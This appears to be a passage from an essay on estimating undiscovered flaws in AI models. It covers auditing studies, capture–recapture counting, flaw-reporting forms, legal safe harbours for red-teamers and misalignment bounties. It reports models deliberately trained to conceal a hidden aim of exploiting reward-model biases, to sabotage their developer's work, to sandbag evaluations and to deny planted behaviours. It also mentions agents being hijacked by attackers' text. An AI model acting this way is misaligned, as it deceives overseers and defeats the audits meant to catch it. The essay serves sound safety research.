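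The 60% of planted flaws that went unreported is an estimate of m, the chance that a real flaw goes unreported. An assessor doesn't have to guess u, λ and s separately, because all three affect how many planted flaws are reported. If the searchers report no real flaws, an assessor who began with a 50% probability that one exists would lower it to about 38%. This estimate is rough, because finding eight of 20 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. It also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones.

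### Anthropic's audit of a hidden aim

In 2025, Anthropic planted a hidden aim in a language model to test whether auditors could discover it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Reward models have biases, and Anthropic trained the language model to exploit them, for example by adding film recommendations nobody asked for, and then to conceal this aim.

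Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Customers of a commercial chatbot can't search its training data either, so their position is closest to that of the team that failed. However, one team's failure is weak evidence about how a large crowd would do.

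Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can download. Two indirect ways of questioning the original model had revealed something about its aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of answers, but they almost never worked on the replica. An automated interrogator also failed almost every time, even when the researchers told it what the secret aim was.

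A human team can attempt such an audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it from scratch. A single agent, with tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same audit while developing the agents. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model in a different set and found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the conversations it picked out.

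### Detection rates in later audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the researchers trained it not to admit. An AI agent investigated each model and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

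The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

The type of behaviour made an even larger difference. With chat access alone, the agent identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Ignoring false alarms, an unsuccessful run would lower a 50% probability that a model withholds information in this way to about 6%, but would lower the same probability for deferring to mistaken users only to 42%, so an average detection rate would be misleading for both behaviours.

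Some audits have gone better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores alone identified only one of the saboteurs, because they missed clear evidence in individual conversations among about 2,100. The test was easy, since the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Catching three out of three is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, at which all three would be caught about 5% of the time (0.37³).

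Auditors did much worse when the models' makers were trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they caught the underperformer they had missed but still got only two out of five right, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

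An audit needs to include some models without hidden behaviours, to measure how often the auditor reports one that isn't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor looked for a hidden quirk in an ordinary Llama model that had none. The auditor correctly reported no quirk only 8% of the time when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, and about half the time under two other sets of instructions. If an auditor reported a hidden behaviour in 58% of the models that have one and 50% of those that don't, a report would raise the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 50% to 54%, and the absence of a report would lower it only to 46%.

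Retraining may reveal differences between models that conversation doesn't. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that had hidden behaviours with five that didn't. Ten kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times per model, did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, and the models that already had it in hidden form learned it faster. This method could help with backdoors because an auditor doesn't have to know the trigger, but the auditor does have to think of the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet tried it in a realistic audit.

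It is unclear how well these detection rates apply to flaws that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing tools in general. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training leaves recognisable traces in a model. They may also be harder to find when a team designs them to escape detection, as in the UK audit.

### Comparing two independent searches

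Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, doesn't require planted flaws. It compares the finds of two groups that searched separately. Suppose one group finds 40 flaws in a model, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 finds are 30% of the total, which gives

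40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. Chance has a large effect on such a small overlap. If nine flaws had appeared on both lists instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 133. With 15, it would have been 80.

Shared methods are a more serious problem. If both groups work from the same published techniques, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the model still has 100 flaws, but the overlap is 24 instead of 12. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The groups have found 46 different flaws, so only four seem to remain when the true number is 54. If the groups instead divide the work, with one testing biology and the other cyberattacks, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

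Some versions of the method can partly correct for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for some bugs being easier to find and some testers being better at finding them. These models need more than two lists, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful results in software inspections.

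No version of capture–recapture can count flaws that none of the groups can find. If the model in the example also had 50 backdoors with unguessable triggers, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. Like the species-discovery estimates, capture–recapture provides no information about the unreached share, u. Planted flaws can provide some if the developer includes kinds that searchers are likely to miss.

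A developer could use the method by running two private bounties at the same time on the same version of a model. It would have to keep both groups' findings secret and leave the flaws unpatched until both bounties ended, which may be unacceptable if a flaw is dangerous.

### Records that would make probing usable

Most public probing leaves too few records for any of these calculations. Suppose instead that a company announced that 20 experienced red-teamers had spent 400 hours trying to get help with cyberattacks from a named version of its model. They faced the same filters as customers, tried 35 kinds of technique, were free to publish, and found nothing. The hours, skills and techniques would help an assessor estimate λ, the scope and access would help with u, and the freedom to publish would help with s. Knowing the version would let the assessor check whether the result still applied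 to the model on sale.

The number of failed attempts matters most, because ten successful jailbreaks could come from 20 tries or from 20 million. Forms for reporting successes often don't ask for basic facts either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Most asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box, but developers also need to know the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

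Their alternative, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields that produces a standard report, which the finder can send to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once. It accepts every kind of flaw, not only security holes, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases reporting. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports by default, because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be valuable to criminals.

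A shared format for reports could also help with capture–recapture by making it easier to tell when two people had found the same flaw independently. Copies of one person's report would have to count only once.

### Rules against testing

Better forms won't help if people are afraid to use them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies, most of which prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests in their terms of service, even for research. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

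Such rules affect what people look for as well as how many people look. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to stay out of trouble, which would raise u for the most dangerous flaws. Others share their findings only with close contacts, which lowers s. These observations come from people who went ahead with their research, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely.

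The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise testers' accounts and lets them appeal mistaken suspensions. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that a company couldn't favour researchers friendly to it.

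One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on how people behave, not on what they call themselves, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This is convincing for most research, but less so for research on weapons, because a later review can't take back a dangerous answer. Approval in advance makes more sense there, even though it reduces the number of people looking for failures.

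OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though its exact scope remained unclear. Some independent evaluators have since adopted common rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish such a policy. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, and treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category.

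Government measures only partly protect people who test deployed AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk systems, but this doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw before it causes harm. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover tests for bias or bad advice. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority, and in 2026 Longpre and colleagues still called such protection essential.

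### Paying for misaligned behaviour

Bounties can also direct searchers towards failures other than jailbreaks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five programmes for bias.

In August and September 2025, Palisade Research ran a bounty for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that nine of the 295 submissions won awards. They marked suggestive phrases in the winning prompts, because an agent nudged towards bad behaviour provides weaker evidence about its own tendencies. They also published the submissions, so outsiders can see many of the failed attempts as well as the winners.

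OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* pays for reports of some harmful actions by agents. A report that an attacker's text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would still succeed against about 100 of 1,000 users. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the existing programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too narrow.

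As with ordinary software bounties, the rewards may be too small to pay for months of searching. In the first few days of OpenAI's safety programme, two reports earned an average of $500, according to DIGIT. By November 2026, OpenAI's bug bounty offered up to $172,000 for exceptional finds (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Higher rewards would attract more skilled searchers, but also more worthless reports. Palisade judged about 33 submissions for each one it rewarded, and deciding whether an agent misbehaved can take longer than checking whether a program crashes. GitHub has split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A private scheme is cheaper to run, but it loses some of the variety of searchers that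 makes a crowd useful.

A developer could test a misalignment bounty by planting a harmless but unwanted behaviour in the model, such as quietly favouring one brand of software during long tasks. If hundreds of paid searchers missed it, their failure to find a hidden goal would be weak evidence that the model had none.
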